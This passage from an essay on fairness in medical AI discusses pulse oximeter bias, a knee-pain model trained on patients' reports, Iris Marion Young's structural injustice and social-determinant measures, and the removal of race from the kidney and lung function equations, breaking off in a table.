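Cystic fibrosis receives 3.4 times as much research funding per patient as sickle cell disease, and no audit of a model can help with that gap. If nobody builds a tool for sickle cell disease, there are no error rates to compare. An excellent model for cystic fibrosis could satisfy every fairness criterion among patients with that disease, and Black Americans would still benefit much less from the technology.

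Lin and Chen describe the same pattern worldwide. By one well-known estimate, less than 10% of global spending on health research goes to diseases that affect more than 90% of the world's people. Lin and Chen also link the neglect of women's health conditions to the shortage of women in science, and mention a supposedly comprehensive health-tracking app that could not record menstruation.

These figures cover research funding, so the effect on AI is an inference, though a plausible one because developers need the datasets that research pays for. Unequal funding isn't automatically unfair, since funders may reasonably prefer more promising science. But cystic fibrosis and sickle cell disease are similarly severe, so a gap this large is hard to justify by patients' needs.

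### Choosing an instrument

A pulse oximeter is a clip that shines light through a fingertip and estimates how much oxygen the blood carries. Oxygen-rich blood absorbs red and infrared light differently from oxygen-poor blood. To turn absorption into a percentage, manufacturers test the device on volunteers who breathe air with less and less oxygen while researchers sample their arterial blood. Melanin, the pigment in skin, also absorbs light, so if most of the volunteers have light skin, the conversion may be less accurate for people with darker skin.

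Michael Sjoding and colleagues at the University of Michigan measured the consequences in a 2020 study in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They compared oximeter readings of 92% to 96%, which would not usually alarm a doctor, with blood samples. The true level was below 88%, which is dangerously low, in 11.7% of the Black patients' measurements and 3.6% of the White patients'.

If an oximeter reads three points too high on a patient with dark skin, a true oxygen level of 88% appears as 91%, and hospital software set to raise an alert at 90% does not raise one. In Jacobs and Wallach's equation, *b* is 3 in this example, and averaging a thousand readings would make the nurse more confident in the wrong number. A developer who trains a model on these readings builds the error into it. Adding race as an input might correct some of the error, but skin colour varies widely within any racial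 group.

Researchers first reported the problem nearly 40 years ago, according to Medical Brief's *Shortcomings of new FDA pulse oximetry guidelines*. The FDA issued its first warning in 2021, MedTech Dive reports, and published draft guidance, *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes*, in January 2025. RAPS, a professional association for regulatory specialists, explains that the draft asks manufacturers to test more people, in laboratories and in ordinary care. Manufacturers would record skin tone both by eye, using a standard chart called the Monk scale, and with an objective method.

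Under the draft, a manufacturer that had shown its device to be accurate across skin tones could say so on the label, and the FDA would publish a list of such devices. Undark (2025) reports that the agency expects some current models to qualify without major changes. Healthcare IT News' *FDA updates guidance on pulse ox devices used in healthcare* adds that the draft doesn't cover oximeters sold for sport or general wellness, which the FDA doesn't review.

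The draft is not binding and will replace the March 2013 guidance only when the FDA finalises it. In June 2026 the FDA's web page on oximeters still listed the draft first among its efforts on the problem. In a critique summarised by Medical Brief, Michael Lipnick and other researchers call the proposal a great step forward but warn that it could have harmful side effects unless the FDA refines it.

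### Choosing a label for a painful knee

Emma Pierson's team built a knee model in 2021 to test two explanations for Black patients' extra pain. The standard X-ray grades might miss damage inside the knee, or the pain might come from something outside the knee, such as stress.

To find out, the researchers trained a neural network to read knee X-rays using the patient's reported pain as the label instead of the radiologist's grade. Their data came from 4,172 Americans who had knee arthritis or a high risk of it. For each knee at each visit, there was an X-ray, a radiologist's grade and the patient's own answers about pain during movements such as straightening the leg. They trained the network on 25,049 of these records and tested it on 11,320 records from 1,295 other people.

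The model's only input was the picture, so it could predict pain only from something visible there. Its scores also predicted pain better than the grades did among patients of the same race, so the result doesn't seem to depend on the model detecting race from the picture, which would have undermined it.

On a 100-point scale, Black patients' pain was 10.6 points worse than other patients'. Comparing patients with the same radiologist's grade reduced the gap to 9.7 points, so the grades accounted for 9% of it. Comparing patients with the same model score reduced the gap to 6.1 points, so the scores accounted for 43%. According to slides on the study from the US National Academies, the model's scores also accounted for twice as much of the gap between richer and poorer patients as the grades did, and 3.6 times as much of the gap between more and less educated patients.

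Much of the pain therefore seems to come from damage in the knee that the standard grades miss. But the model explained only about 16% of the variation in pain between knees, compared with 10% for the grades, and left more than half of the racial gap unexplained.

The team also ran an experiment that helps separate the effect of the label from the effect of the data. A model trained without any Black patients still accounted for 2.3 times as much of the racial gap as the grades did. Models trained on equally large but diverse groups averaged 4.9 times as much. Changing the label helped by itself, and diverse data roughly doubled the benefit. Data therefore matters too, though supporters of the design-choice view sometimes write as if it hardly did.

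Patients are more likely to get a new knee if they have both severe pain and a high grade. By one estimate, if surgeons used the model's score instead of the grade and counted the same number of knees as severely damaged, the share of Black patients' knees that qualified would rise from 11% to 22%. But the estimate comes from a simulation, and the study couldn't identify which features of the knee the model was using.

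### The algorithm as one part of a treatment

A drug helps only at the right dose, on the right schedule and for the right patients. McCradden, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *A normative framework for artificial intelligence as a sociotechnical system in healthcare*, think we should evaluate medical AI the same way. They use the term "intervention ensemble" for a model together with the knowledge and practices people need to benefit from it. They illustrate the framework's six elements with IDx-DR, an AI system the FDA has authorised to detect diabetic eye disease.

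| Element | What it looks like for IDx-DR |
|---|---|
| A defined use | Finding more than mild retinopathy in adults with diabetes who have no earlier diagnosis of it |
| A task linked to that use | Recommending either a specialist or a later scan |
| A performance threshold | Detecting more than 75% of cases and correctly clearing more than 77.5% of healthy patients |
| Performance across groups | No significant difference by race, ethnicity or sex in the main trial |
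| Conditions and limits of use | No use for other eye diseases or for people without diabetes |
| Monitoring | Checks that performance holds up when the clinic or the software changes |

The threshold shows how much judgement such a table can conceal. A system could meet it and still miss almost a quarter of cases. The trial paper defends the figure by comparing it with the performance of eye specialists, who detect only 33% to 73% of cases under similar conditions. That comparison is reasonable if the alternative is one of those specialists, but less reassuring if it is a national programme with several trained graders.

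The trial measured accuracy, so it couldn't show whether patients kept more of their sight. McCradden and colleagues treat this as a serious gap. They cite reviews in which two fifths of the AI tools tested in clinical trials did no better than standard care, and they want trials to measure patients' outcomes, overall and in each group. They also warn that "sex" in a dataset may come from a health card or a doctor's impression, rather than from the hormones, anatomy or experiences of sexism that affect the disease.

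The framework would have exposed the flaw in the care-management algorithm, because predicting cost is a poor way to find patients in need, which was the algorithm's stated use. The framework helps less when the stated use is itself the problem. McCradden and colleagues accept greater efficiency as a legitimate aim, so a hospital could define its use as cutting costs and satisfy most of the six elements.

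### Is a better label just another technical fix?

One objection to the design-choice view is that its remedies are still technical. Building a better oximeter is engineering, and choosing a better label means using a different column in a spreadsheet. If these are the remedies, the view may be only a more thorough version of the statistical view, with developers still in charge.

For oximeters, the objection is largely right. Everyone agrees on what the device is for, and a blood sample gives the true value, so engineers can tell when they have succeeded. But regulators still have to judge how large a difference between skin tones is acceptable, how many people a manufacturer must test and whether older devices can stay on sale. The first reports of the problem are four decades old, which suggests that engineering wasn't the only obstacle.

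The knee study involved a larger judgement about which label to train on. The National Academies slides describe the modelling as "a very straightforward ML problem" once the data exist, but there is no equivalent of a blood sample for the severity of arthritis. The radiologist's opinion may be the better label if the grade is meant to record visible wear on the joint, but there is a strong case for using the patient's own report if the aim is to find people whose pain surgery could relieve. Accuracy can't settle the choice, because a model trained on either label will look best when tested against that label. Grote and Keeling single out the study because the researchers built the algorithm specifically to remedy a disparity, a goal they had to choose before training began.

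A fix is purely technical if it leaves a tool's purpose unchanged. Recalibrating an oximeter is therefore purely technical, but replacing the knee grade is not, even though it may be easier to program. For sickle cell disease, there may be no tool to fix until a funder decides that the disease deserves one.

The objection is partly right, because good judgement can't supply data that developers don't have. The car-loan team knew that dealers' decisions would make a better label than credit scores, but the dealers had little reason to share them. Hospitals everywhere store X-rays with a radiologist's report, but very few also record how much the knee hurts. Pierson's team could use patients' pain as a label because the US National Institutes of Health had funded a study that collected pain reports from thousands of people. Without such reports, developers can't train a model to predict pain,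 even if they would prefer to.

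## The view that the injustice lies in the social structure

Patients' options, like developers', depend partly on what other people have provided. Someone who needs two buses to reach a clinic will find it harder to keep appointments than someone with a car. Supporters of the structural view think the main injustice lies in whatever makes some people's options so much worse than others', and that a clinical algorithm is only one part of that. They take the idea from the political philosopher Iris Marion Young, who wrote about housing, sweatshops and city politics.

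### More than a fair division

Philosophers often treat justice as a question of how money, jobs and treatments should be distributed. Young, in *Justice and the Politics of Difference* (1990), calls this the distributive paradigm. Its followers imagine people as separate individuals and compare how much each one has. Young objects to treating distribution as the whole of justice, though she thinks it matters a great deal and that getting basic goods to people in severe need has to come first.

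Comparing bundles leaves out the institutions that produce them. Young describes a rural town in Massachusetts that fought plans for a huge hazardous waste plant because state law gave residents no right to refuse it. In an Ohio city where a major employer was about to close its factory, people laughed off talk of compensation because they were angry that a private company could put half the city out of work without consulting anyone. Both complaints were about who gets to decide, so a bigger share of something would not have answered either.

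Some philosophers respond by adding power, opportunity and self-respect to the list of goods. Young replies that people can't hold these the way they hold money, because they depend on how people deal with each other. For example, a hospital can give a patient a seat on the committee that buys its software, but whether she has any power there depends on how the other members respond when she objects.

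Young noticed that discussions of justice in medicine also tend to concern the allocation of treatments and expensive equipment. Kasirzadeh (2022), in *Algorithmic Fairness and Structural Injustice*, argues that most fairness criteria for algorithms belong to the same tradition, because they distribute material goods, such as loans, or computational ones, such as accurate predictions. Equalised odds, for instance, is a rule for distributing a model's errors.

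### Sandy

In *Political Responsibility and Structural Injustice*, Young (2003) tells the story of Sandy, a fictional White single mother of two who works as a sales clerk in a suburban mall. A developer has bought her run-down building in the city and plans to turn it into condominiums. Sandy already spends more than three hours a day commuting by bus, so she looks for a flat near her job, but the few she finds are very expensive. The waiting time for a housing subsidy is about two years. She spends her savings on a down payment for a car and, after two months of searching, settles for a small flat 45 minutes' drive from work. Then she learns that the landlord, like most landlords, wants three months' rent as a deposit. She can't pay it, and she and her children face homelessness.

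Young concludes that Sandy suffers an injustice caused by the normal workings of markets, planning and finance. Nobody in the story has mistreated Sandy, and one letting agent even tries hard to help her. Sandy isn't at fault either, since she has a steady job and looks after her children well. Young also refuses to call her situation bad luck, like being struck by lightning, because anyone could predict that this kind of housing market will leave many people in the same position.

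Young's fullest account is in *Responsibility for Justice*. According to a review of the book in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, she left it unfinished, and it was published in 2011, after her death. In a passage that Kasirzadeh quotes, as do Lin and Chen, she describes structural injustice as a situation in which social processes place "large groups of persons under systematic threat of domination or deprivation". These people risk losing the means to develop and use their abilities. She adds that the same processes allow others to dominate or to have a wide range of opportunities.

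A threat is enough under this definition, so Sandy would suffer structural injustice even if a cousin lent her the deposit. The part about other people's opportunities is more doubtful. In a chapter of *What Is Structural Injustice?*, edited by Browne and McKeown (2024), the philosopher Jonathan Wolff prefers to read the definition as describing one kind of structural injustice rather than setting conditions for every kind. He thinks harm that leaves people severely vulnerable matters most, whether or not anyone gains from it. This seems right for health care, where a late diagnosis may benefit nobody.

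### How the parts form a structure

Following Young and the philosopher Sally Haslanger, Lin and Chen sort the components of a social structure into norms, schemas and resources. Norms include laws and informal rules, such as the three-month deposit. Schemas are shared meanings, such as the idea that suburbs are better than city centres for bringing up children. Resources include housing and public transport.

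These components form a structure because they influence one another. In Young's example, people who think of the suburbs as safer and more comfortable move there, and good schools and shops follow them. Some city neighbourhoods lose residents and money and become less comfortable, as people expected. Sandy shares this preference for the suburbs, so she looks for a home there, but she can't afford the rent. Young stresses that structures exist only in what people do, although past decisions also leave physical traces. For example, a railway line that bypasses a district continues to limit its residents long after it was planned.

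Something similar could happen around an eye clinic. A woman with diabetes misses her screening because her employer never gives time off at short notice. The clinic's staff stop phoning patients who miss appointments because they assume these patients don't care about their health. The managers notice low attendance and move the camera to a busier site, which adds an hour to the woman's journey the following year. The employer, the staff and the managers all have understandable reasons, but together they have made her more likely to lose her sight.

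### Why equal performance is not enough

Suppose the clinic now installs software that grades photographs equally well for every group. Lin and Chen warn that such software may still reproduce an unjust structure. Their argument, which is close to Kasirzadeh's, can be set out in five premises and a conclusion:

1. What a patient gains from a clinical tool depends partly on how well it performs for her, and partly on her social position, which affects whether she gets tested and whether she can get treatment afterwards.
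2. In an unjust society, some groups are in much worse positions than others through no fault of their own.
3. A parity criterion compares only how the tool performs on the people it is used on, so the tool can satisfy it however unequal their positions are.
4. A tool that satisfies the criterion can therefore leave the inequality between groups as it was, or even increase it.
5. Justice requires a society to reduce this kind of inequality.

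Conclusion: satisfying a parity criterion is not enough for justice.

Some invented figures illustrate the fourth premise. Two groups each include 1,000 people with treatable eye disease. In group A, 80% attend screening and 90% of those diagnosed get treatment. In group B, 50% attend and 60% of those diagnosed get treatment.

| | Treated in group A | Treated in group B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
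| Human graders catch 80% of cases in both groups | 576 | 240 | 336 |
| Software catches 90% in both groups | 648 | 270 | 378 |
| Perfect software catches 100% in both groups | 720 | 300 | 420 |

The detection rates are equal in every row, but the difference between the groups grows as the software improves, because more of group A's patients are in a position to benefit. That difference is no reason to reject the software, which gets 30 more people in group B treated even when it is imperfect. But group B would gain more if the clinic kept its human graders and raised the group's attendance to 80%, which would get 144 more of its members treated.

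People who put sound prediction first can accept nearly all of this. Hedden, for example, says injustice may lie in background conditions and not in the algorithm, so he could agree that group B suffers an injustice and still deny that the software is unfair. The fifth premise is the most politically controversial, since a libertarian may not think society owes group B anything more. The argument shows only that parity isn't sufficient. Unequal detection rates could still make group B's situation even worse, so a hospital has good reason to check them.

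### Whether to call the algorithm unfair

Supporters of the structural view disagree about what to call an algorithm that performs equally well for everyone in an unjust society.

Kasirzadeh gives the example of Mandy, a low-paid single mother in a city where a technology company has driven up housing costs. Her landlord evicts her so he can renovate and raise the rent. Under public pressure, the company offers low-interest loans through an algorithm that satisfies a fairness criterion, and announces that it has put social justice into practice. Mandy gets the maximum loan, but rents have not fallen, so she will probably fall into debt. Kasirzadeh accepts that the allocation may be fair by the criterion, but thinks this matters little morally if nobody deals with the cause of the problem. Kasirzadeh sees distributive and structural justice as complements, and thinks an assessment of an algorithm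 should cover both.

The example shows how a company could use a fairness criterion for publicity, but it fits medicine less well. A loan can leave Mandy worse off, while a correct diagnosis usually helps a patient even if her flat is still damp. Mandy's case is also less purely structural than Sandy's, because Kasirzadeh describes a particular organisation, the company, as a major cause of the high rents.

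Lin and Chen go further and redefine AI bias as AI interacting with other social factors in a way that worsens existing inequality, burdening some groups and giving others unearned benefits. They trace this through four stages: choosing a problem, preparing the data, developing and validating the model, and deploying it. They give examples from each stage beyond the research funding gap between cystic fibrosis and sickle cell disease. Most of the American patient data used to train medical algorithms comes from California, Massachusetts and New York. One of the largest databases for skin cancer models consists disproportionately of images of light skin. During validation, someone has to decide which kinds of error to compare. At deployment, hospitals in wealthy areas are better able to buy a good cancer tool.

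Whether the eye software in the table counts as biased depends on which comparison matters, and Lin and Chen's definition doesn't settle this. The difference between the groups grows from 336 to 378 patients, which looks like worsening inequality. But group A still gets 2.4 times as many treatments as group B, and nobody in group B is worse off.

In *AI and Structural Injustice*, Himmelreich and Lim keep the narrower meaning of fairness as treating like cases alike. They say that fairness in this sense often fails to produce justice and can conflict with it. A university that holds all applicants to the same test score treats them alike, but poorer students may have had no chance to prepare. Preferential admission might be unfair in this sense and still be what justice requires.

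Himmelreich and Lim also distinguish structural explanations of why a disadvantage persists from theories of justice, which are used to judge whether it is wrong. The other accounts tend to merge these two tasks. Their explanations of the lower spending on Black patients in the care-management case resemble those of Obermeyer and colleagues, and include patients' mistrust of medicine. Researchers often blame this mistrust on the Tuskegee study, in which US government doctors left Black men's syphilis untreated for decades. Himmelreich and Lim reply that too few Black Americans know about the study for it to be the main cause.

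Their vocabulary is the most useful of the three because it lets people say that the eye software is fair and the attendance gap is unjust. Under Lin and Chen's definition, people would first have to argue about whether the software is biased, even though they may already agree on what the clinic should do.

The three accounts also differ on how AI relates to the social structure. Lin and Chen treat AI as one component of it, and Kasirzadeh similarly describes algorithms as participants in social relations. Himmelreich and Lim leave the question open. If AI belongs to the basic structure of society, as the tax system does, philosophers may need new principles of justice for it, but if hospitals merely use it as a tool, the principles that already apply to hospitals might be enough.

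They also draw on John Rawls, the best-known modern theorist of distributive justice, who said that principles of justice are about the basic structure. Silva (2025), in *Justice and AI Fairness*, thinks Rawls is the wrong guide to AI bias. By the worst off, Rawls meant people with the least income and wealth, so his principle about them doesn't directly address race or sex. Silva prefers Young because she explains how everyday habits keep some groups at a disadvantage. He illustrates such habits by adapting an exercise in which the schoolteacher Jane Elliott told her class that blue-eyed children were superior. In his version, the teacher seats the brown-eyed children at the back, gets used to not looking there, and eventually stops noticing a clever girl's raised hand. Silva thinks people often need to compare experiences with others before they can recognise and name such a habit.

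### Objections

Lin and Chen offer nine recommendations, spread over the four stages, for software engineers who accept this argument but don't know how to act on it. Before building anything, developers should study the inequalities around the problem and involve marginalised groups in choosing which problem to work on. Later they should check whether the label repeats an existing injustice, as Pierson's team did with knee pain, and after deployment they should keep measuring the tool's effects. For decisions about values, Lin and Chen suggest assemblies of ordinary people, selected to resemble the population and given time and information to discuss the issue.

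These suggestions are sensible, but most only give developers things to consider, so two hospitals could follow all nine and reach opposite conclusions about the same product. Himmelreich and Lim admit that structural injustice is hard to understand, and say that engineers can hardly be expected to anticipate its effects on their own when even social scientists struggle. The view is more helpful to whoever controls the budget. A health service that follows patients from invitation to treatment, as in the table, can see whether better software or better attendance would help more people. A developer with a contract to improve detection may not be free to act on that finding.

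Another objection is that the view applies words like "bias" too broadly. Estlund (2020) describes a similar worry about "structural racism". Some people think it is illegitimate to call a society racist when no individual in it is a bigot, because the word gets its force from its use for personal hatred. Lin and Chen's definition of AI bias is open to the same complaint. Rich hospitals usually get new scanners and drugs first, so by similar reasoning most medical inventions would count as biased.

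Lin and Chen could reply that they are changing the concept on purpose. They say they are asking which meaning of "bias" would be most useful, and a broad one directs attention to harms that audits miss. But a broad meaning also makes it harder to distinguish an oximeter that misreads dark skin, which an engineer needs to fix, from an accurate one that poor clinics need money to buy.

Wolff accepts the idea of structural injustice but requires critics to show that a social structure exists, that it harms people and that the harm is unjust. Millions of shoppers switching to the internet may harm local shops, but this isn't obviously unjust to owners who still make a decent profit. Harm to people who are already disadvantaged is a much stronger candidate for injustice. Wolff also warns that talk of structures can become intellectually lazy. Critics of a clinical algorithm should therefore be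 able to name the rules, habits or shortages they think cause the harm.

The most practical worry is that blaming the social structure gives companies an excuse for faulty models. The manufacturer of the care-management algorithm might have said that the algorithm only reflected how much hospitals spend, and that American society was responsible for the gap. Wolff notes that people tend to explain their own misfortunes by structural factors and other people's by their behaviour: "Structure for me, agency for you." A company could similarly blame society for its model's errors while blaming patients for missing appointments.

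Young's theory doesn't support this excuse. She distinguished structural injustice from wrongs that can be traced to a particular person or institution. Lin and Chen point out that her account of shared responsibility, the social connection model, was meant to add to ordinary liability, not replace it. The care-management case involved both kinds of problem. Structural causes explain why hospitals spent less on Black patients, but not why developers used spending to measure need. They could have chosen differently, as the manufacturer's later prototype showed.

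Identifiable people or organizations can also create social structures. According to Wolff, several critics think Young separated structural injustice too sharply from deliberate wrongdoing, because powerful companies can create structures that trap people. Governments can do the same through law. *State Mediated Structural Injustice* (Blog of the APA, 2025) discusses a worker called Toni, whose race, sex and poor background already limited her options. Legal rules that looked legitimate then added to her disadvantage and helped trap her in poverty even though she had a job. When a particular rule does this much damage, people who call the injustice structural should look to the legislators who can change the rule.

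### Whether structure can be measured

Researchers who want to audit a social structure need something to measure. In *Beyond Sensitive Attributes, ML Fairness Should Quantify Structural Injustice via Social Determinants*, a paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning, Tang, London and colleagues (2026), including Kasirzadeh, propose measuring social determinants. They criticise fairness researchers for concentrating on personal characteristics such as race and sex. Standard datasets often leave out addresses, so researchers cannot use them to compare neighbourhoods.

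Tang and colleagues define a social determinant by three conditions. It must belong to a context, such as a neighbourhood or institution, so that everyone there has the same value. Social forces, such as investment or policy, must substantially shape how it varies from place to place. If researchers calculate it by combining data on individuals, they must not group those individuals by the characteristics they are measuring. The table shows how they classify five variables.

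| Variable | Belongs to a context? | Shaped by social forces? | Grouping independent of the people described? | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person's race | No | – | – | Sensitive attribute |
| ZIP code | Yes | No | Yes | Not a social determinant |
| Racial mix of a redlined district | Yes | Yes | No | Proxy for race |
| Racial mix of a ZIP code area | Yes | Yes | Yes | Social determinant |
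| School funding per pupil in a ZIP code area | Yes | Yes | Yes | Social determinant |

A ZIP code is an administrative label, although it can indicate real conditions such as air quality. Tang and colleagues explain that a government can improve the schools or the air within a ZIP code, but nobody can improve the ZIP code itself. Redlined districts fail the third condition because the officials who drew these maps of lending risk in the 1930s based the boundaries on residents' race, whereas the Post Office drew ZIP code boundaries for other reasons.

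That last distinction matters to statisticians but can matter less to residents, since a segregated neighbourhood may have the same poor clinic whoever drew its boundaries. Tang and colleagues also define a sensitive attribute as "an intrinsic attribute of the individual", which is at odds with other structural accounts. Himmelreich and Lim, for example, stress that the effects of race depend on how society treats it. For them, a person's race isn't as separate from the social structure as the table suggests.

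Still, the distinction between people and places is useful because averages can hide large differences within a group. Using Californian census data from 2023, Tang and colleagues found that Black women's median annual income was $38,000 in the least deprived areas, $23,800 in the middle ones and $18,800 in the most deprived. Incomes differ partly by definition, since areas count as deprived largely because the people there are poor. But an audit that compared only Black women with White women would miss these differences among Black women.

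Remedies aimed at one group can also overlook people who share its disadvantages. In a simplified model of university admissions, Tang and colleagues proved that a quota for underrepresented minorities can work against other applicants from poor areas. These applicants went to the same bad schools but must compete with richer applicants for the remaining places.

Their medical evidence comes from OSF HealthCare, an American health system serving towns and rural areas. The researchers collected about 54,000 screening mammogram records from around 45,000 patients between 2012 and 2022. They compared White women in the most and least deprived quarters of the area rankings. Women in the poorer areas had their first mammogram more than three years later on average, and the medians were nearly five years apart. The health system recommends the same screening everywhere, so different advice can't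 explain the gap. An audit by race and sex would have put all these women in one category.

The finding is consistent with poor transport or a shortage of clinics, but the researchers didn't measure either. If the poorer areas have older populations, age could explain some of the gap. The records also contain only 1.2 mammograms per patient over eleven years, so they may miss earlier ones, including any that women had elsewhere. The comparison also excludes women who never had a mammogram.

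Tang and colleagues ran a simulation to estimate what earlier screening might achieve. They created 100,000 imaginary people in a rich region and 100,000 in a poor one, and used national cancer rates to decide who developed breast cancer and when. They assigned 10,000 screenings and drew each person's age at first screening from the real data. They counted a screening as an early detection if it took place in or before the year the cancer began, because they assumed the person would keep having regular mammograms.

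When all 10,000 screenings went to the poor region, they led to 1,367 ± 33 early detections. With the same number of screenings but the rich region's ages, the figure rose to 1,461 ± 36, a gain of 94, or about 7%, from earlier timing alone.

This is a fairly small gain, and it depends on generous assumptions. If a cancer begins 20 years after a woman's first mammogram, the simulation still counts it as detected early, because it assumes she never stopped attending. Women are least likely to keep attending where clinics are hardest to reach. The simulation also assumes that some policy has succeeded in bringing women in sooner, without modelling any particular one, such as a bus service or a mobile clinic. Tang and colleagues say that their results are not causal claims about structural barriers. The simulation doesn't test a clinical algorithm, so it can't show whether changing the structure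 would do more good than improving a model.

Tang and colleagues argue against treating deprivation as just another characteristic to enter into the existing fairness formulas. Those formulas are designed to detect discrimination against kinds of people, they say, while a social determinant is a condition that someone could change. They still propose a new measure, Social Determinant Parity, which would compare outcomes, or a model's predictions, between areas with different levels of deprivation. The measure would have the same weakness as other parity criteria if hospitals applied it only to a model's predictions, but applying it to outcomes, such as the age at which women are first screened, would reveal gaps that no test of the software could find.

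Young might also have worried about deprivation scores. She objected to treating power as a thing that people have more or less of, and a deprivation score similarly reduces the relations between tenants, employers and clinics to one number for each area. A health service can use the score to find where women are being screened late, but someone would have to ask the women to find out whether the cause is the bus timetable, the clinic's opening hours or an employer's rules, and who could change it.

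## What happened when race was taken out of clinical equations

If the structural view is right, rewriting a formula should do little about health inequality, because most of the inequality has other causes. American medicine has come close to testing this since 2020 by abandoning many race adjustments, which give patients with identical test results different scores according to their recorded race. *What Medicine Taught Us About Fairness and What It Missed* (Adibi and Sadatsafavi, 2026) reports at least 42 clinical calculators that use race or ethnicity. Medical societies have revised the ones for kidney function, lung function, heart risk and vaginal birth after a caesarean. These are short equations, so deleting race from them removes its influence, whereas an AI model can sometimes infer race from an X-ray.

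### Why doctors adjusted for race

Doctors judge kidney disease by how many millilitres of blood the kidneys filter per minute. Measuring this directly is laborious, so laboratories estimate it from creatinine, a waste product of muscle that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail. In studies from the 1990s, Black participants had more creatinine in their blood. According to HCPLive's *OPTN Policy Gave Back Time, Increased Transplants for Black Kidney Candidates*, researchers attributed this to greater muscle mass, an explanation the article calls a misconception and a stereotype. From 1999, a standard equation raised Black patients' estimated filtration rates to compensate. Some of the studies behind the equation included few Black patients, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *An effort to remedy harm from a race-based kidney test* (2026).

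Race adjustment in lung testing has a longer history. A spirometer measures how much air a person can blow out. Tall people blow out more than short people, so laboratories compare each result with the value expected for someone of the same age, sex and height. Samuel Cartwright, a pro-slavery plantation doctor in the 19th century, used spirometer readings to claim a 20% "deficiency" in Black people's lungs. But in 1978 American regulators required a race adjustment for cotton workers to stop employers from rejecting Black applicants because of their lower readings. Adibi and Sadatsafavi report that 53% of North American laboratories in a 1990 survey still made no ethnic correction. The main American and European respiratory societies began recommending race-specific equations in 2005.

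The birth calculator estimates a woman's chance of a vaginal delivery after an earlier caesarean. The original version gave Black and Hispanic women lower estimates than White women with the same medical history, because fewer of them in the data had delivered vaginally.

Critics object to using race as a category because genetic ancestry correlates poorly with common racial groupings, as KFF's *Use of Race in Clinical Diagnosis and Decision Making* explains. They also object to treating the effects of bad conditions as normal. If polluted air has reduced a Black patient's lung capacity, comparing her only with other Black people makes the reduced capacity look healthy. The birth calculator could also reinforce its own predictions, because a doctor who sees a low score may steer a Black woman towards another caesarean, which adds to the records of Black women who did not give birth vaginally.

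### Refitting the kidney equation

The equation that American laboratories adopted after 2009 multiplied a Black patient's estimated kidney function by 1.159. This mattered most near 20, because patients can start to build up time on the transplant waiting list once their estimate falls below that level. Suppose a White man and a Black man have the same age and the same blood test, and the equation gives both of them 18 before any adjustment. The White man qualifies, but the Black man doesn't because his estimate is raised to 18 × 1.159, or about 20.9.

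He would have to wait until his unadjusted estimate fell to 17.3, since 17.3 × 1.159 is about 20. If his estimate fell by two points a year, he would qualify about 16 months later than a White man with the same disease.

In July 2020 the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology set up a task force, which spent ten months comparing possible replacements. The easiest option was to delete the race factor and give everyone the estimate for non-Black patients. The European laboratory medicine federation prefers this, according to *CYSTATIN C*, a review of kidney testing in diabetes. But the other numbers in the equation were calculated with the race factor included, so they may not be the best ones without it.

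The task force instead recommended a refitted equation, for which researchers had estimated all the numbers again without using race. For a patient with raised creatinine, the two versions are

2009: 141 × (*c*/*κ*)⁻¹·²⁰⁹ × 0.993ᵃᵍᵉ × 1.018 if female × 1.159 if Black

2021: 142 × (*c*/*κ*)⁻¹·²⁰⁰ × 0.9938ᵃᵍᵉ × 1.012 if female

where *c* is creatinine in milligrams per decilitre and *κ* is 0.7 for women and 0.9 for men. The table gives the results for a 50-year-old man with a creatinine level of 3.69.

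| Equation | If he is Black | If he is not Black |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 20.9 | 18.0 |
| 2009 with the race factor deleted | 18.0 | 18.0 |
| 2021 | 19.1 | 19.1 |

The refitted equation gives a value between the two old ones. A Black man with these results now qualifies for the waiting list, and a White man still does. But a 50-year-old White man whose old estimate was 19 now gets about 20.2 and has to wait a little longer to qualify.

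The refit equation is also less accurate. It tends to underestimate Black patients' kidney function and slightly overestimate everyone else's. An underestimate helps a patient who wants to join the transplant list, but it could lead her doctor to prescribe too low a dose of a drug or avoid the drug altogether. The National Kidney Foundation (2026) and American pharmacy organisations nevertheless called in June for a nationwide move to race-free estimates in decisions about medication.

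### Giving back lost waiting time

In mid-2022 the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network, which runs the American transplant system, required race-free estimates for new patients on the kidney list. As *Care of Adults with Advanced Chronic Kidney Disease* explains, this did not help Black patients who were already waiting and might have joined years earlier under a different equation. In January 2023 the network therefore ordered hospitals to search those patients' old records, work out when each would have qualified, and credit them with the lost time.

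Rohan Khazanchi led a study of the results among 181,314 transplant candidates. Between January 2023 and June 2025, hospitals gave waiting-time credits to 21,119 people, according to HealthDay (2026). The median credit was 1.7 years, which is substantial compared with the average wait of three to five years. The credits totaled 51,061 years.

Of the patients with credits, 7,484 received a kidney during the study. Many would have received one anyway, so the researchers estimated the policy's effect by comparing the trend in transplants before and after it began. The rate for Black candidates jumped by 5.3 transplants per 1,000 listings when the policy began. For everyone else the change was 0.6, which could easily have been chance.

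After the jump, the transplant rate for Black candidates gradually fell by 0.10 transplants per 1,000 listings per month. Pranav Garimella, chief medical officer of the American Kidney Fund, told HCPLive that progress had flattened because the policy had now made up for a historical wrong. He may be right, but the rate for other candidates fell at the same pace, so the decline doesn't suggest that Black patients lost their gains relative to everyone else.

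L. Ebony Boulware, who wrote a commentary on the study, took the result as a sign that the policy had not harmed patients of other races. In *Removing race from kidney function algorithm helped more Black patients access transplants*, Oza (2026) reports that Khazanchi is more cautious, warning that more kidneys may have become available after the policy began. If the supply had been fixed, moving some patients up the list would have made others wait longer. That wouldn't make the credits unfair, because some of those patients had been ahead only as a result of the old equation.

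The credits required much more than a technical fix. Laboratories could have used the new equation for years without moving anyone already on the transplant list. Earlier transplants also required a national order and staff with time to look through old files.

### Lungs, jobs and disability pay

The Global Lung Function Initiative, an international research group, published separate equations for several racial groups in 2012. Its 2022 replacement gives everyone of the same age, sex and height the same expected lung function, calculated so that four racial groups contribute equally. The American Thoracic Society recommended the new version in 2023.

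Suppose a Black woman can blow out 2.0 litres of air in one second. The old equations give an expected value of 2.7 litres for a Black woman of her age and height, and 3.2 litres for a White woman. The new equation gives 3.0 litres for both. Her result falls from 74% of the expected value to 67%, though her lungs haven't changed. If she is a veteran with a lung disease from her military service, her disability rating on this measure rises from 10% to 30%, which increases her disability payments. If she wants to be a firefighter, she may no longer qualify, because a common standard excludes anyone below 70%.

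Switching completely to the new equation could change whether 12.5 million Americans count as having impaired breathing, according to estimates published in 2024. The table shows the net changes for Black and White Americans.

| Outcome | Black Americans | White Americans |
|---|---|---|
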